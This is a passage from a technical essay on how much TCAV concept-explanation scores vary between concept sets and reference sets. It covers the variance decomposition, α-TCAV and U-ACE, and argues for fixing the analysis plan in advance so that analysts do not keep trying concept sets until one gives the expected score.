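$$T_{ij} = \mu + c_i + r_j + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall mean, $c_i$ the effect of concept set i, $r_j$ the effect of reference set j, and $e_{ij}$ the interaction, which is whatever is peculiar to that pairing. With K concept sets and L reference sets, the analyst first estimates the variance of the interaction from what remains after removing the row and column means:

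$$\hat\sigma_I^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\left(T_{ij} - \bar T_{i\cdot} - \bar T_{\cdot j} + \bar T\right)^2}{(K-1)(L-1)}$$

The variances due to concept sets and references are then

$$\hat\sigma_C^2 = s_C^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma_I^2}{L}, \qquad \hat\sigma_R^2 = s_R^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma_I^2}{K}$$

where $s_C^2$ is the variance of the row means and $s_R^2$ that of the column means. For the table, the standard deviations are about 0.15 for concept sets, 0.05 for references and 0.02 for the interaction.

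With the difference of means, an input's sensitivity is its gradient times the concept mean, minus its gradient times the reference mean. The concept and reference sets contribute separately to this sensitivity, so an interaction between them in the TCAV score can only come from counting how many sensitivities are positive. A fitted classifier can add its own interaction, which includes any randomness in the fitting. That randomness is probably small, since Wenkmann and Garreau changed the classifier's random starting point in their income experiment and got almost identical variance curves.

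With the usual 500 runs and one concept set, the standard deviation due to references falls from 0.05 to 0.05/√500 = 0.002, but the standard deviation between concept sets stays at 0.15, so the total is still 0.15. If the analyst pairs 25 independent concept sets with 20 reference sets, which also makes 500 CAVs, the standard error is about 0.03. This takes very little computation if each CAV is a difference of means, because all 500 can be built from 45 averages.

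Four concept sets give only a rough estimate of how much TCAV scores vary between sets. Even if the sets were independent, a 95% confidence interval around the estimated standard deviation of 0.15 would run from about 0.09 to over 0.5. With ten sets and the same estimate, the interval would narrow to between 0.10 and 0.27.

The four sets in the table also aren't independent, because each source was split into two of them. The source averages, 0.72 and 0.48, differ by 0.24, while the halves within a source differ by 0.08 and 0.12. That suggests a real difference between fabrics and coats, but with two halves per source, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. If the question is about stripes from any source, the analyst has just two independent observations. The standard error of the overall mean is then about 0.12, so the mean of 0.60 can't be distinguished from 0.5.

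### Many runs or many references?

Wenkmann and Garreau give separate advice for people who need a stable CAV and people who need a stable TCAV score. For those who need a stable CAV, for example to steer a model or remove a bias, they recommend the difference of means with as many references as the computing budget allows, because doubling the number of references (N) halves the variance due to them. Computing time rose in proportion to N for all three kinds of CAV they timed. On the census data, the difference of means gave the most stable CAV for any given amount of computing time.

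For a stable score, they recommend averaging many runs with a modest number of references each. Averaging also reduces the scatter from borderline inputs, whereas adding references may not. When they divided 2,000 references among different numbers of runs, the variance of the average score fell as the number of runs rose. Doubling the number of runs took about 1.5 times as long.

Their fitted curves show how much there is to gain. If one run with N references has a score variance of a/N + b, then dividing R references among s runs gives

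$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{a\,s}{R} + b\right) = \frac{a}{R} + \frac{b}{s}$$

For the early ResNet-50 layer with logistic regression, a is 0.0396 and b is 0.00134. With 2,000 references, the standard deviation is about 0.037 for a single run, 0.009 for 20 runs of 100, and 0.005 for 200 runs of 10. (The figure for a single run stretches the curve far beyond the 300 references they tested.)

The 200 runs of 10 look best by this measure, but they are a poor choice. Schnoor and colleagues object to splitting because small runs pull the expected score towards 0.5.

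I think the disagreement matters less for references, because random photographs are plentiful. An analyst can usually do 50 runs with 1,000 references each and get low variance without much bias. The disagreement matters a great deal for concept pictures, because dividing 60 pictures among 10 runs would leave six for each.

Neither recommendation covers the choice of concept pictures, which Wenkmann and Garreau keep fixed in their main analysis. They warn that even a larger concept set can represent the concept badly. In the table above, following their advice for stable scores with the fabrics alone would have given a very stable score of 0.72.

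### Carrying the uncertainty into the score

A different approach is to build the uncertainty about the examples into the explanation itself. Schnoor and colleagues do this in α-TCAV by replacing each input's yes-or-no vote with a probability. They compute one CAV from all the examples and estimate how much each input's sensitivity $S_i$ would vary if someone redrew them. With m inputs in the class, the score becomes

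$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

where $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of the sensitivity over redraws. For the difference of means, with $g_i$ the gradient for input i,

$$\tau_i^2 = \frac{g_i^\top \Sigma_+\, g_i}{M} + \frac{g_i^\top \Sigma_-\, g_i}{N}$$

Under their normal model, and with no prior preference for either sign, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

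If a zebra photograph has a sensitivity of 0.1 and the activations have a variance of 1 along its gradient, then τ is 0.18 with 30 striped pictures and 3,000 references. The photograph therefore counts as Φ(0.54), or 0.71, whereas ordinary TCAV counts it as 1. If the analyst kept only the uncertainty term for the references, τ would be 0.018 and the photograph would again count as practically 1. To estimate the variance for the striped pictures, the analyst can take the dot product of each picture's activations with the gradient and compute the variance of the 30 results, which avoids a covariance matrix for 100,000 activations.

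Another setting of the method has the same expected score as the usual multi-run average, but Schnoor and colleagues put its variance about a third lower. They tested it in their bird experiments, with three networks and 250 redraws per setting.

The main limitation is that τ measures only the variation among pictures the analyst already has. The analyst can't tell from thirty pictures of fabric how far the CAV would move with pictures of animal coats. So α-TCAV can replace part of step 1, but the analyst still needs a second source of pictures.

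Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, address a related problem, which is that a probe dataset may contain few or no examples of a concept. Their method, U-ACE, starts from the concept's name. CLIP scores how well each probe image matches the name, and U-ACE looks for a direction in the explained model's features that reproduces those scores. If the best direction fits poorly, the concept gets a large error. A Bayesian regression then explains the class logit using all the concepts together, and gives less weight to those with large errors. In the simplified version that they analyse, the weight of concept k is

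$$v_k = \frac{u_k \cdot w}{u_k \cdot u_k + \lambda\sigma_k^2}$$

where $w$ is the direction that determines the output, $u_k$ the concept's average vector, $\sigma_k^2$ its noise and λ the strength of the correction. If both dot products are 1, a noise-free concept gets a weight of 1, and one with λσ² = 1 gets 0.5.

The first test used a small network that separates red and green images from blue and white ones. Red and green should matter equally for their class. When red images were removed from the probe dataset, most methods estimated the importance of red incorrectly. U-ACE's estimate for red had a wide margin of error and wasn't significantly different from its estimate for green.

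Piratla and colleagues repeated the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal in a larger test, with a ResNet-18 scene classifier, about 730 concepts and 50 scene classes. They ranked the concepts by importance for each class, scaled the ranks to run from 0 to 1, and measured how much the ranks changed between datasets. They also measured the distance from a regression on human concept labels, which they treat as the closest thing to a correct answer. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

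| Method | Change between datasets | Distance from label regression, ADE20k | Distance from label regression, Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on human labels | 0.41 | – | – |
| TCAV | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| U-ACE | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Another CLIP-based method, weak penalty | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The TCAV row comes closest to showing how TCAV's conclusions, not just its vectors, change between these two datasets. Two unrelated rankings would differ by 0.33 on average over all concepts, and by up to 0.5 for concepts at the top of one list, so a change of 0.41 indicates no more agreement than chance. But the comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage because it uses the last layer before the logits, where a single CAV can only score 0 or 1 for a class.

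A small change doesn't by itself make a method good, since a method that ranked concepts alphabetically would never change. The method in the last row is more stable than U-ACE but much further from the human labels. The regression on human labels changes as much as TCAV does, so some of the change probably reflects real differences between the datasets, which an explanation perhaps should show.

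An analyst also can't use U-ACE to check whether 30 particular striped pictures are adequate, because it takes no concept pictures. It depends on CLIP instead, and Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that their margins of error don't cover errors caused by CLIP's own limitations. Neither method did well on CUB, and U-ACE did slightly worse than TCAV. Its ten most important attributes included 1.34 of the label regression's top ten on average, against 1.68 for TCAV.

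They retrained concept vectors 100 times with different seeds and data splits, and the spread was a poor guide to which concepts a classifier would get wrong. Its cosine similarity with the error rates was −0.13, compared with 0.36 for U-ACE's measure. A CAV can be consistent across retraining runs and still be inaccurate, for instance if it reliably detects water instead of boats. The low similarity therefore need not count against the two-way design, which uses the spread between concept sets to estimate how much the result would change with other examples.

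### Trying concept sets until one works

If scores vary between concept sets with a standard deviation of 0.15, analysts can easily find whatever effect they expect. Even if a concept's scores averaged exactly 0.5 over all reasonable concept sets, about 98% of sets would give a significant result at the 5% level, given 500 runs per set and a standard error of 0.002. Half of those results would be positive, so an analyst who expects a positive effect would find one with the first set 49% of the time and within three sets 87% of the time. The highest score from ten sets would average 0.73.

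This can happen without dishonesty. An analyst might get a score of 0.38, look through the pictures, notice that some show creases instead of stripes, replace them and get 0.61. The new set may well be better, but the analyst might never have looked for creases if the first score had been 0.61.

There is usually no correct answer to check the choice against. Piratla and colleagues mention the same difficulty in tuning their method, and say that they set one of its thresholds "somewhat arbitrarily". The best protection is to settle the following before computing any scores for the class in question:

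- a definition of the concept in words, including borderline cases such as creases or pinstripes
- the sources and search terms, and a rule for removing bad pictures, which someone who hasn't seen the scores should apply
- the values of M and N, and the number of concept sets and reference sets
- the layers, the type of CAV, the penalty, and whether to average activations over positions
- the classes, and what would count as support, such as a mean above 0.5 for every source

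This list follows from the arithmetic above, not from published TCAV guidance. It allows selection rules that don't depend on the score itself, such as a minimum AUC on unseen pictures or Pfau and colleagues' preference for sets whose null scores vary little, as long as the analyst states the rule in advance.

Some trial and error is unavoidable, especially with an unfamiliar model. The analyst can experiment on a pilot set and then collect new pictures for the real test. The published results should include the plan, the pictures or their identifiers, the full table of scores, and every concept set the analyst tried, with the reason for dropping any of them. Readers will interpret a score of 0.73 very differently if they know it was the highest of ten.
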